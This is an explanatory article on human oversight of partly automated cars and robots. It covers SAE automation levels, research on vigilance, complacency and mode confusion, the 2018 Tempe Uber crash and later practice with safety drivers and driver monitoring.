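# Human oversight of partly autonomous vehicles and robots: handover, shared control and public trust after early incidents

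## Who is in control: the roles of human and machine

In human oversight of automation, a vehicle or robot runs itself most of the time and a person handles what it cannot. The person may sit behind the wheel, stand beside a factory arm or work at a screen in another state. Some machines need that person's constant attention, while others need only an occasional answer to a question. People commonly call both kinds "autonomous", so the word is a poor guide to who should be doing what.

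A vehicle travelling along a motorway and into a city may meet a wrecked car blocking its lane. Three arrangements can get it past the wreck. These correspond to Levels 2, 3 and 4 in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). This engineering standard, also known as J3016, supplies most of the field's vocabulary.

In a Level 2 car, the system steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road. The driver must brake for hazards whether or not the system reacts, and nobody else is responsible for noticing what it misses. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a report by the US crash investigator NTSB, examines two crashes involving Level 2 cars. In one, in February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary Honda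 at about 75 mph on a highway in San Antonio, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's records show no braking or steering by the driver or the system before the impact. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because at such speeds the sensors are more likely to mistake a sign or a bridge support for a stopped car, and braking unnecessarily endangers the traffic behind. The car had a separate automatic emergency braking system, but Ford told the investigators that it would not expect the current generation of that system to react in those conditions. At that speed, therefore, only the driver could be relied on to detect a stopped car. The owner's manual did not specifically mention the 65 mph cut-off.

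In a Level 3 car, the driver can read while the software does all the driving, including monitoring the road for wrecks. When the software meets a wreck it cannot get around, it issues a takeover request, a signal that the driver should resume driving, and the driver steers past. The driver is expected to notice the request, but not the wreck itself.

The Level 4 car is empty. Its software stops for the wreck and sends a query to a remote employee, who might mark out a new path for the software to drive. The software also has to detect its own failures and reach a safe stop without help. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a real empty Waymo taxi stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. Its software sent a remote agent in Michigan the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent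 replied "No", and the taxi drove past the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash. The account is preliminary, and the investigators have not yet determined a cause. Although the agent's answer came just before the taxi moved off, the agent did no driving under the formal definitions.

### Dividing the driving task

SAE bases its levels of driving automation on the dynamic driving task, which consists of steering, controlling speed, watching for objects and events, responding to them, planning manoeuvres and signalling to others. The task does not include choosing a destination or departure time. A system counts as driving automation only if it performs part of this task continuously. Automatic emergency braking does not qualify because it acts only briefly and leaves the driver's role unchanged.

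The last two questions in the scheme are who performs the fallback, meaning the response when the system fails or leaves the conditions it can handle, and whether those conditions have limits.

| Level | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system, one each | Driver | Driver | Limited |
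| 2: partial automation | System | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: conditional automation | System | System | Person ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: high automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: full automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

The operating domain is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which a system's designers mean it to work. SAE's examples include a vehicle that runs only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The domain matters as much as the level. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have been Level 4 for decades, yet they are far easier to build than a Level 3 car for open roads in bad weather. For this reason SAE International insists that the numbers are labels and do not rank systems by merit or sophistication. It also rejects fractional levels, so a hands-free system that needs a watching driver is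 Level 2, even if the industry calls it "Level 2+". Kommersant's *Классификация беспилотных авто по SAE* reports that no system had reached Level 5 by the start of 2026.

The minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that a vehicle should reach when it cannot or should not continue the trip. At Levels 1 and 2 the driver brings the car to this state, at Level 3 the person who takes over does so if necessary, and at Levels 4 and 5 the system must do so alone. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes the term as where a vehicle stops and what it does while stopped. This broad description covers pulling onto the shoulder, returning to a depot, and even stopping in a live lane, as the Honda in San Antonio was. "Minimal" here has to mean the least risk available in the circumstances, which may still be considerable on a fast road at night.

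The levels are limited as evidence about safety because the manufacturer assigns them to express a design intention, which no set of tests can confirm. A level describes what the manufacturer expects of a person, not whether the person does it, so someone who has fallen asleep in a Level 3 car still holds the role of the person ready to take over. Similarly, a Level 4 prototype stays Level 4 even if a safety driver, a paid employee who intervenes if the automation fails, sits in it throughout. SAE's committee also advises strongly against the everyday phrase "the driver has control", since lawyers and engineers mean different things by "control". It prefers to ask who performs which part of the driving task.

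### The same seat, two different jobs

Levels 2 and 3 differ in who has to detect a problem, even though the person sits in the same seat, facing the same wheel, at both levels.

A Level 2 driver must monitor, which means looking for trouble before anything signals it, while a Level 3 driver only has to be receptive. SAE compares being receptive to noticing a fire alarm when it rings, without having monitored it beforehand. A receptive driver must respond to takeover requests and to obvious mechanical failures such as a burst tyre, but need not check whether the software has detected a lorry ahead.

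Level 3 software must detect when it is about to leave its operating domain or when one of its own parts has failed, and it must keep driving for at least several seconds after asking the driver to take over. A Level 2 system does not have to do this. It can miss a hazard without giving a warning, because it is designed for a driver who is watching the road.

The typical failure at Level 2 is a driver who has stopped watching the road. At Level 3, it is a takeover request that comes too late or reaches someone who cannot respond in time. How much time people need depends heavily on what they were doing. Wintersberger, Green and Riener, in *Am I Driving or Are You or Are We Both?*, distinguish the moment when a driver is physically able to steer from the later moment when the driver fully understands the surrounding traffic. If nobody responds, the vehicle may brake to a stop in its current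 path. Some Level 3 systems can also pull over when there is a clear shoulder, but a system that could reliably do so everywhere in its operating domain would be Level 4.

The boundary between Levels 3 and 4 causes as much confusion as the one between Levels 2 and 3, because a Level 4 car may also prompt someone to drive. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* distinguishes trips where you must drive when prompted to remain safe (Level 3) from trips where you need to do so only to reach your destination (Level 4). If a passenger in a Level 4 car sleeps through the end of the motorway, the car parks before reaching the destination, perhaps somewhere inconvenient.

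A person's role can also change during a trip, because the levels describe the feature in use, not the whole car. The demands on the driver can change even within Level 2, so the driver has to know which mode is active at all times. BlueCruise, for example, lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways at up to 80 mph. If the driver accelerates beyond that speed, the system switches to a mode that requires hands on the wheel, and the instrument panel shows a different icon.

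### An older scale, and machines other than cars

SAE's scheme describes a task that goes on continuously. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had earlier approached the matter one decision at a time. Their 1978 report on remotely operated undersea machines set out ten steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The person does all the deciding and gives the result to the computer to carry out.
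2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer also suggests one option, which the person may ignore.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not perform it.
5. The computer selects an action and performs it if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and gives the person time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
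8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its program calls for a report.
10. The program also settles whether to do the job at all.

Cars fit this scale awkwardly. A Level 2 system acts without waiting for approval and the driver can overrule it at any time, but nothing guarantees the advance notice that step 6 requires. The exchange in Austin does not fit either. At step 5, the software would have proposed driving past the bus and waited for approval. The actual prompt was a factual question, and the software chose the manoeuvre after receiving the answer. Unlike SAE's table, the older scale does address whether anybody finds out what a machine did after it has acted.

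The same roles recur in robots, though rarely under the same names. With the most familiar type of surgical robot, the surgeon sits at a console and moves a pair of handles, and instruments inside the patient copy the movement on a smaller scale with the tremor filtered out. The surgeon chooses every movement, like a remote driver who drives a vehicle over a communications link. Orthopaedic robots can take on more of the task. In one design, the surgeon holds the cutting tool while the arm resists any push beyond the planned region of bone. In another, the arm mills the bone by itself and the surgeon watches, ready to stop it.

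A welding arm in a fenced factory cell is closer to Level 4, with an operating domain a few metres across. It repeats its program without anyone watching each movement, and an interlock stops it if someone opens the gate. Technicians come when it jams. A delivery robot on a pavement works in harder surroundings. It travels at about walking pace and handles ordinary obstacles itself. When something blocks it, a remote employee can give it guidance or steer it.

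These machines differ most in whether stopping makes them safe. Halting the factory arm usually ends the danger. A delivery robot that halts halfway across a road becomes an obstacle, and a surgical robot that halts mid-operation leaves a patient who still needs the operation finished. The surgical team must therefore be able to continue without the robot, however automated it is.

### Four kinds of human involvement

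The levels and steps reflect four things a person can do for a machine that mostly runs itself. All four are in commercial use, on very different scales.

A Level 2 driver's job is to monitor the car continuously, just as a surgeon watches a robot mill bone. Manufacturers are now spreading this arrangement faster than any other on the roads, according to S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026). The United States never formally prohibited hands-free driving, while mainland China prohibits it. A United Nations regulation for driver assistance allows it on highways if the car monitors the driver constantly.

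At Level 3, the driver must take over when the car requests it, and the market for such cars has been shrinking. According to Kommersant, Honda sold the first one in 2021. BMW and Mercedes-Benz followed with systems that cost €6,000 to €7,000 and, until recently, worked only in good weather, at up to 60 km/h, on approved German motorways. S&P Global reported in April 2026 that BMW was withdrawing its system from the revised 7 Series this year and that Stellantis had shelved its own project in 2025. S&P Global also expected Mercedes-Benz to withdraw its system from the S-Class and EQS. It blames high cost, weak demand, slow regulation and manufacturers' liability at Level 3. The relevant UN regulation now permits 130 km/h and automated lane changes, but only a few countries, including Germany, have written it into national law. China is preparing for wider use. China Daily's *Safety standard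 unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that the country's industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard in August. Motorpage's *Китай вводит единые требования безопасности для беспилотных автомобилей* adds that the standard takes effect in July 2027 and requires Level 3 vehicles to have a function for handing control to the driver immediately.

In shared control, human and machine work the same controls at the same time. Companies seldom advertise it as a separate product. They build it into other products, such as the orthopaedic arm that resists the surgeon's hand. BlueCruise has a mild form of shared control. The driver can turn the wheel a little while the system is steering, and the system stays engaged as long as the car remains in its lane.

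In remote assistance, a distant person gives information or advice to a Level 4 vehicle with nobody at the wheel, while the software goes on driving. If a system relies on a distant person to take over the driving when it fails, even occasionally, SAE International classes it as Level 3, so a company's claim to Level 4 depends partly on what its remote staff do. Waymo has carried passengers in driverless taxis since 2020. In December 2025 it recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update after cars in Austin had passed stopped school buses, so its fleet had at least that many vehicles at the time. Common guidance for remote assistants came years after the service began, when AVSC (2026), an industry consortium for automated vehicle safety, published recommendations on training and assessing them in August 2026.

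## Why people supervise automation poorly

A Level 2 driver, a surgeon standing by while a robot mills bone and a safety driver in a test car have much the same job: watching a machine that nearly always works. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the 1940s, first with radar operators and later with pilots and control-room staff. They have found that people fail at it in several distinct ways, which need different remedies. For example, a rest break helps someone whose attention has worn down, but not someone who has misread which mode the machine is in.

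### Falling vigilance

Radar operators on anti-submarine patrol in the Second World War tended to miss more echoes the longer they watched. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, built a laboratory version of their task and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). A pointer moved round a blank clock face, one step a second. Participants had to press a key whenever it jumped two steps instead of one, which happened twelve times in each half-hour, at irregular intervals. Over the two-hour test, they missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour, then 26%, 27% and 28% in the next three.

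In Mackworth's experiments, most of the decline in participants' performance occurred within about 30 minutes and did not require fatigue in the ordinary sense. When Mackworth telephoned participants partway through and asked them to do better, their performance recovered for a while. Alternating half-hours of watching and rest prevented most of the decline.

Researchers still disagree about why people monitor automation poorly. One account is that monitoring gives people too little to do, so their minds wander. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful* (2008), Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews argue instead that people rate monitoring tasks as demanding, and that performance falls because sustained attention uses up a limited resource.

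The clock test did not measure vigilance in driving. A road offers more to look at than a blank dial, which should help drivers stay alert. But Mackworth's signal came every two and a half minutes on average, and a driver may wait months for an automated car to make a dangerous mistake.

### Overreliance and complacency

Even an alert supervisor may choose to look away. In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished three ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on automation when one should not. Disuse is ignoring or switching off automation that would have helped, often after too many false alarms. Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a task without considering how this affects the person left in charge.

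Complacency is the form of overreliance in which a person checks the machine less often than its record justifies. The standard experiment is by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Participants flew a simple simulation in which they steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. They were also supposed to catch any faults the system missed. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. Participants caught about 33% of the missed faults when reliability was constant and about 82% when it varied.

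A second experiment removed the steering and fuel tasks. With only the gauges to watch, people caught nearly all the faults the automation missed, whichever system they had. This kind of complacency therefore seems to come from people shifting their attention from whatever appears to be working on its own to something else. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that the effect occurred in experts as well as novices, and that practice and instructions did not remove it.

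Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed fault does not prove complacency. Nobody can watch everything at once, so someone who rarely checks a reliable instrument may be dividing their attention sensibly and still miss an important fault. To show complacency, an experimenter would have to work out how often an ideal observer would look, then show that people look less often. This is a good objection to the word "complacency", which implies blame, but it does little to reassure car designers, because the fault goes unnoticed either way.

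### Losing track of the situation

Someone who has stopped following events needs time to catch up before they can act well. Mica Endsley, an engineer who studies human performance, divides situation awareness into perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. She and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects it in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Participants made route decisions in a car-navigation task with a simulated expert system. The system's role ranged from giving no help, to advising, to sharing decisions, to making every decision itself. Then the system failed and participants had to decide alone.

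After the automation failed, people who had worked under full automation took longer to decide than people who had been deciding by hand all along. Intermediate levels of help did less harm. Participants under full automation perceived the basic facts of the situation about as well as anyone else but understood them less well. Endsley and Kiris attributed this largely to passive processing, since people understand a decision less well when they watch it being made than when they make it themselves.

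On a road, a driver might therefore be watching the traffic and still not have worked out which car is about to pull in. Participants in the experiment chose routes at a desk, without the time pressure of an emergency, so the results are better evidence for the mechanism than for any estimate of the delay in a moving car.

### Mode confusion

Many automated systems behave differently in different modes, and an action that is right in one can be wrong in another. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995), by Nadine Sarter and David Woods, describes this problem in airline cockpits. On older autopilots, the pilot changed the mode. Newer flight computers also change mode by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude, so the pilot has to keep track of changes that nobody in the cockpit made. In an earlier experiment, Sarter and Woods put twenty experienced airline pilots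 through a simulated Boeing 737 flight. The pilots handled routine work well, and gaps in their understanding of the automation emerged mainly in unusual situations with little time to spare.

Such confusion can last more than a day, as it did aboard the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Soon after the ship left Bermuda in June 1995, the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading, and marked the change with a few small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by those estimates for about 34 hours without the officers noticing, and the ship ran aground off Nantucket, 17 miles from where they believed it was.

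Partly automated cars pose a milder form of the same risk. For example, a driver who misses BlueCruise's switch from hands-free to hands-on driving does not know that they must now hold the wheel.

### Loss of skill

Lisanne Bainbridge's essay *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is about industrial process control and contains no experiment, but its argument has held up. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks. Physical and mental skills fade without use, so a once-skilled operator may become clumsy. Yet operators take over when something has gone wrong and the task is harder than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, where a person rarely intervenes, may need the greatest investment in training.

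In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, taking automation away step by step. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with cognitive tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out the next navigation step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Manual skills thus seem to survive disuse better than the ability to keep track of the flight and think ahead.

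There is less evidence that drivers lose their manual skills, because most people with a Level 2 car still drive by hand on many trips. Surgeons may be at greater risk, because those who do nearly all their cases with a robot get little practice at finishing an operation without one.

### Why a more reliable machine can be harder to supervise

Most of these failures get worse as the machine improves. People watch for what they expect to see, and those who supervise reliable automation come to expect nothing to go wrong. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed a strong effect of rarity in *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), though they did not study automation. Volunteers looked for tools in cluttered pictures resembling baggage X-rays. They missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

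Drivers who relax as automation becomes more reliable can cancel out the gain in safety. Suppose a car makes λ dangerous errors per mile and the driver catches a share *d* of them, so that λ(1 − *d*) errors per mile get through. If a hypothetical system errs once every 1,000 miles and its driver catches 95% of the errors, one gets through every 20,000 miles. If the system becomes ten times more reliable but the driver learns to relax and catches only half of its errors, one still gets through every 20,000 miles. If the driver instead caught 80%, one would get through every 50,000 miles. More reliable automation therefore improves safety only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the share of missed errors rises.

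Recent consumer software has become more reliable, which can leave drivers with even less practice at intervening. Tesla's Full Self-Driving, a Level 2 system despite its name, used to hand control straight back to the driver when it met certain errors. A version from around the start of 2026 keeps trying to recover by itself, as Hurd reported in *The Tesla Robotaxis Roaming Austin ‘Without Safety Monitors’ Are Accompanied by Cars* (2026). That January, a car running this version went from Los Angeles to New York without a human takeover, and the recovery function activated twice on the way.

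In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues ranked automated systems by how much of the work they did, from gathering and interpreting information to choosing an action and carrying it out. As the systems did more, people's routine performance improved and their workload fell, but they became less aware of the situation and performed worse when the automation failed. Wickens and others call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder. Awareness and performance during failures were most likely to suffer once a system moved from interpreting information to choosing the action, as when a car goes from blind-spot warnings to automated steering.

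Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute how far the pattern extends. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they examined data from nuclear operators in realistic control-room simulators and did not find the predicted trade-off. They doubt that results from simple laboratory tasks carry over to professionals doing complicated work. Wickens and colleagues replied that the nuclear data were not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. Eighteen experiments are not many, and the dispute is unresolved. It may matter less for cars, since private drivers have neither a nuclear operator's training nor a crew to notice what they miss.

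### Calibrated trust

Too much trust can make people inattentive, and too little can make them switch off useful systems. The usual account of how much trust is appropriate comes from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). *Trust in Automation* defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help you reach your goals when the outcome is uncertain and you could lose by it. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. The aim is calibrated trust, which matches what the automation can do. Overtrust exceeds the machine's abilities and leads to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and leads to disuse.

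Lee and See add two further properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in capability. It is poor if a system's ability varies widely but the driver's trust hardly changes. Specificity is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the machine as a whole. A driver with well-calibrated, specific trust would let BlueCruise keep the lane on a clear highway but rely on it very little to respond to stopped cars at 75 mph. The owner's manual for the Ford in San Antonio did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, so the driver could hardly have calibrated their trust to that limit by reading it.

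Calibrating trust is a limited goal, for a reason close to Moray and Inagaki's objection. Someone who correctly believes that a car fails once in 10,000 miles will also correctly believe that it is very unlikely to fail in the next minute. Watching is worthwhile because of the harm a rare failure could do, and people learn nothing about that harm from everyday experience until a failure happens.

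### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The most closely documented failure of supervision on the road happened in Tempe, Arizona, at 9:58 on a Sunday evening, when a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The system was meant to do all the driving on mapped routes. Uber required the safety driver to watch the road, keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, and intervene in an emergency. The sequence below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

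| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 44 | The safety driver looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the pedestrian; the software classes her as a vehicle outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | It reclassifies her as a vehicle, again stationary |
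| 3.9 | 44.8 | It still classes her as a vehicle and predicts that she will travel along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | The classification alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle, stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | It predicts that the bicycle will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | It reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer round her |
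| 1.2 | 43.2 | It reclassifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path; steering round her is no longer possible, and a one-second delay begins |
| About 1 | 43 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The safety driver turns the wheel, which disengages the system |
| 0.7 after impact | 37 | The safety driver brakes |

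The car slowed slightly in the last few seconds because it was approaching a planned right turn. It was not reacting to the pedestrian.

The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict her path because it discarded an object's past positions every time it changed the object's classification. After each change, it treated her as a new object with no history of movement, and so repeatedly treated her as stationary or predicted that she would follow the lane. It could predict that someone would cross away from a crosswalk only if it had consistently classified them as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one.

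Uber had built in the delay deliberately and called it action suppression. Whenever avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or building up the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, the software waited one second before responding. This allowed time for the software to check that the hazard was real and for the driver to take over. Uber feared that false detections would otherwise make the car brake violently. If the collision was still avoidable after that second, the car braked to its limit. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The limit on how fast braking could build up mattered at least as much as the limit on how hard the car could brake, because braking takes 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum at that rate, and the software had only 1.2 seconds left when it recognised the emergency.

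The car gave no alert when the delay began, so the person the delay was meant to help had no way to know that the car was waiting.

### Which failures were at work

Complacency fits the evidence best. During the 31.5 minutes that Uber's car was moving on public roads, the safety driver spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put her phone. She looked down 23 times in roughly the last three minutes. Streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet had logged no input from her. She had driven the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. The NTSB called her distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and listed Uber's failure to guard against complacency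 among the contributing causes.

When a job produces the same lapse in many people, firing them one at a time does not deal with the cause. Watching television at the wheel is misconduct, and prosecutors later charged the Uber operator who did it, but other operators had behaved similarly. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber found 18 operators breaking its phone policy. It found them through infrequent spot-checks that usually followed a report, so the true number may well have been higher.

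The record gives less support to the idea that the operator's vigilance declined in the way Mackworth measured. Her longest look away from the road, 26.5 seconds, came about 15 minutes after the car entered public roads, on the same stretch where the crash later happened. Vigilance usually declines over the first half-hour, and she had stopped watching closely before that time had passed.

The last second before the impact illustrates the out-of-the-loop problem. When the operator looked up, she had about one second to find the pedestrian, realize that the car was not going to stop and choose a response. She began steering 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked after it. NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start to react, enough to stop the car in time. Streetlights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view.

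She responded much better to an alarm earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash. The system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. That situation was easier, but her response still took fifteen times as long as the warning she had before the impact. She could answer an alert, which is roughly what a Level 3 driver must do. Uber instead relied on her to notice hazards unprompted, which is harder, and designed the alert to come after she had failed to notice one.

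The operator knew that the system was driving, so mode confusion in the usual sense played no part. But the silent delay resembles what Sarter and Woods described. The car had entered a state in which it would not brake hard, and even an operator watching the road would have seen no sign of this except that the car was not braking.

I would not count loss of skill as a cause, because the investigators ruled out inexperience and inadequate knowledge of the system, and there was no time for skill to make a difference.

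She trusted the system too much, but the job had given her little help in judging how far to trust it. Operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing mid-road while the system was driving. The software could handle a crossing pedestrian it had recognised, so it presumably coped with some of these encounters, and each success would have given operators a reason to relax. Uber's collision record was also reassuring. Its test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode since September 2016, and the Uber car had struck something in only two of them.

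### What Uber had removed

Uber relied heavily on the safety driver partly because it had removed other protections. A standard Volvo XC90 has a collision warning and automatic emergency braking that can detect pedestrians. Uber switched both off whenever its own system was driving, because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because Volvo's brake controller could not resolve conflicting commands.

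Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's path with its own systems active. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably optimistic, because the simulation assumed perfectly working sensors and the car was travelling at about 43 mph, the highest speed the pedestrian function was designed for. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-safety organisation, supports the general result. A standard XC90 at the crash speed either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed a good deal before hitting it.

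Uber had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one in the autumn of 2017. Before then, one person watched the road while another sat in the passenger seat and noted unusual events on a laptop. A new tablet made the note-taking simpler, so Uber gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road occasionally to use the tablet. She also no longer had a colleague who might have spotted a hazard, and who would presumably have said something about the television programme she was watching.

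Uber's remaining check on its operators was a camera pointing at the driver's seat. NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. No colleague had reported her, and she had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. The Tempe centre had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators each. That ratio does not look unreasonable, but the supervisors seldom watched the video.

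Each of these decisions can be defended on its own, since each had a technical or commercial reason and left some other protection in place. Together they left an inattentive person as a pedestrian's only protection against the software's known weaknesses. Uber had the same problem supervising its operators, because their supervisors trusted them much as the operators trusted the car.

### Safety drivers since Tempe

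Uber reversed most of these decisions when it resumed road tests in December 2018. It put two people in each car again, and the one at the wheel no longer had to take notes. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor when the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also cut the maximum time in the driver's seat from 10 hours to 4 hours per shift, with a break after 2. Drivers could therefore still go 2 hours without a break, although the performance of Mackworth's participants declined within 30 minutes.

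Uber also changed the car so that it relied less on the driver. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on. The software now kept an object's history when its classification changed, accounted for people crossing mid-road, and braked hard even when it could only reduce the force of an impact. Uber removed the one-second delay and quadrupled the limit on how fast braking could build up, so the car reached full braking in about a third of a second. Uber reported no rise in false hard braking in its first tests, but these were only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at up to 25 mph and don't show how the same settings would perform at 45 mph.

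When Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, each car carried a monitor in the front passenger seat, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. Monitors in that seat have no steering wheel or pedals in front of them, so they cannot hover over the controls as Uber's operators were meant to. Tesla tested cars without monitors in December 2025, and in January 2026 it began carrying passengers in a few such cars while keeping monitors in the rest of the fleet.

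Riders' videos from January showed another car following taxis that had no one in the front seats. Hurd described these as chase cars carrying the monitors who used to sit inside the taxis. BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City* noted that nobody had officially confirmed what the second car was for. Any monitors in it would have had a worse view of the road ahead than someone in the taxi, and would have had to intervene over a radio link. By August the Austin fleet appeared to be running without supervision on board, as Bonk reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (2026). In early September Tesla began carrying passengers there in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA told reporters that it was evaluating the rollout, according to *US safety regulator says it is evaluating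 Tesla’s Cybercab rollout* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In a lawsuit about the safety drivers in Tesla's test cars in Houston, former manager Javier Medrano claims that Tesla made him responsible for 38 operators, although its own baseline was 15 per manager, and fired him for objecting (Engadget, *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*). His duties included auditing driving clips and riding along every week, the checks that Uber neglected. He says he was so short of sleep that he took an operator's call about a crash while asleep and gave her unsafe guidance. The suit also alleges that Tesla trained operators to delay intervening until the last possible moment so that it could collect data (SlashGear, *Ex-Tesla Manager Labels Self-Driving Car Tests 'Highly Dangerous' In New Lawsuit*). No court has ruled on these claims. If the claim about training is true, operators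 would lose the few seconds that an attentive driver in Tempe would have needed.

Safety drivers also face a different hazard from the car's sudden braking and swerving, which injured at least 24 of them at Waymo and Zoox in 2024 and 2025, according to Richman (2026) in *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*. Richman and the other press accounts all rely on a TechCrunch analysis of US workplace-safety records. Most of the injuries were sprains, back pain and whiplash. One driver missed 175 days of work after a Waymo braked hard for children in its path. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes another driver, in Phoenix, who could not work for more than 150 days after the car braked for unexplained reasons. Zoox drivers reported abrupt stops for debris that was not there.

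Uber had added its one-second delay to prevent this sort of braking. A car that brakes at every doubtful detection hurts the people inside it and may be hit from behind, but waiting to be sure could mean hitting someone. Presumably everyone wants the car to brake for children, even if it gives a passenger a sore neck. False alarms are harder to excuse, and they may also affect supervision, since Parasuraman and Riley found that people who get too many of them start to disregard the system. A test driver could then override justified braking.

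Waymo answered that its cars had driven tens of millions of miles with human operators, and Zoox said the injuries were few compared with its millions of test miles. According to Gizmodo's *Waymo, Zoox Vehicles Still Causing Injuries to Test Drivers*, injuries rose as the companies, Waymo especially, tested in more cities and drove more miles. The count alone therefore cannot show whether the cars have become rougher. In one case, a Waymo began reversing unexpectedly, and its fast-turning steering wheel caught the driver's hand and bent it until he heard a crack. This bears on how safety drivers are told to sit, because hands held close to the wheel save time in an emergency but can be caught if the wheel turns by itself.

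## Monitoring the driver's attention

Uber had a camera pointing at its safety driver's seat and supervisors who could have watched the recordings. Someone who buys a Level 2 car has no supervisor, so manufacturers use software, called a driver monitoring system, to judge whether the driver is attentive and issue alerts if not. The system has to infer attention from a few physical signs, such as a hand on the wheel or the direction of the eyes, which a driver can show while thinking about something else.

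### From sensor to intervention

Most systems follow the same sequence. A sensor measures something about the driver's hands or face, and software turns the measurement into a judgement, such as whether the driver's eyes are on the road. If the judgement is negative, a timer starts. When the timer runs out, the car issues an alert, followed by more insistent ones if the driver ignores it. Eventually the car slows down or locks the driver out of the automation.

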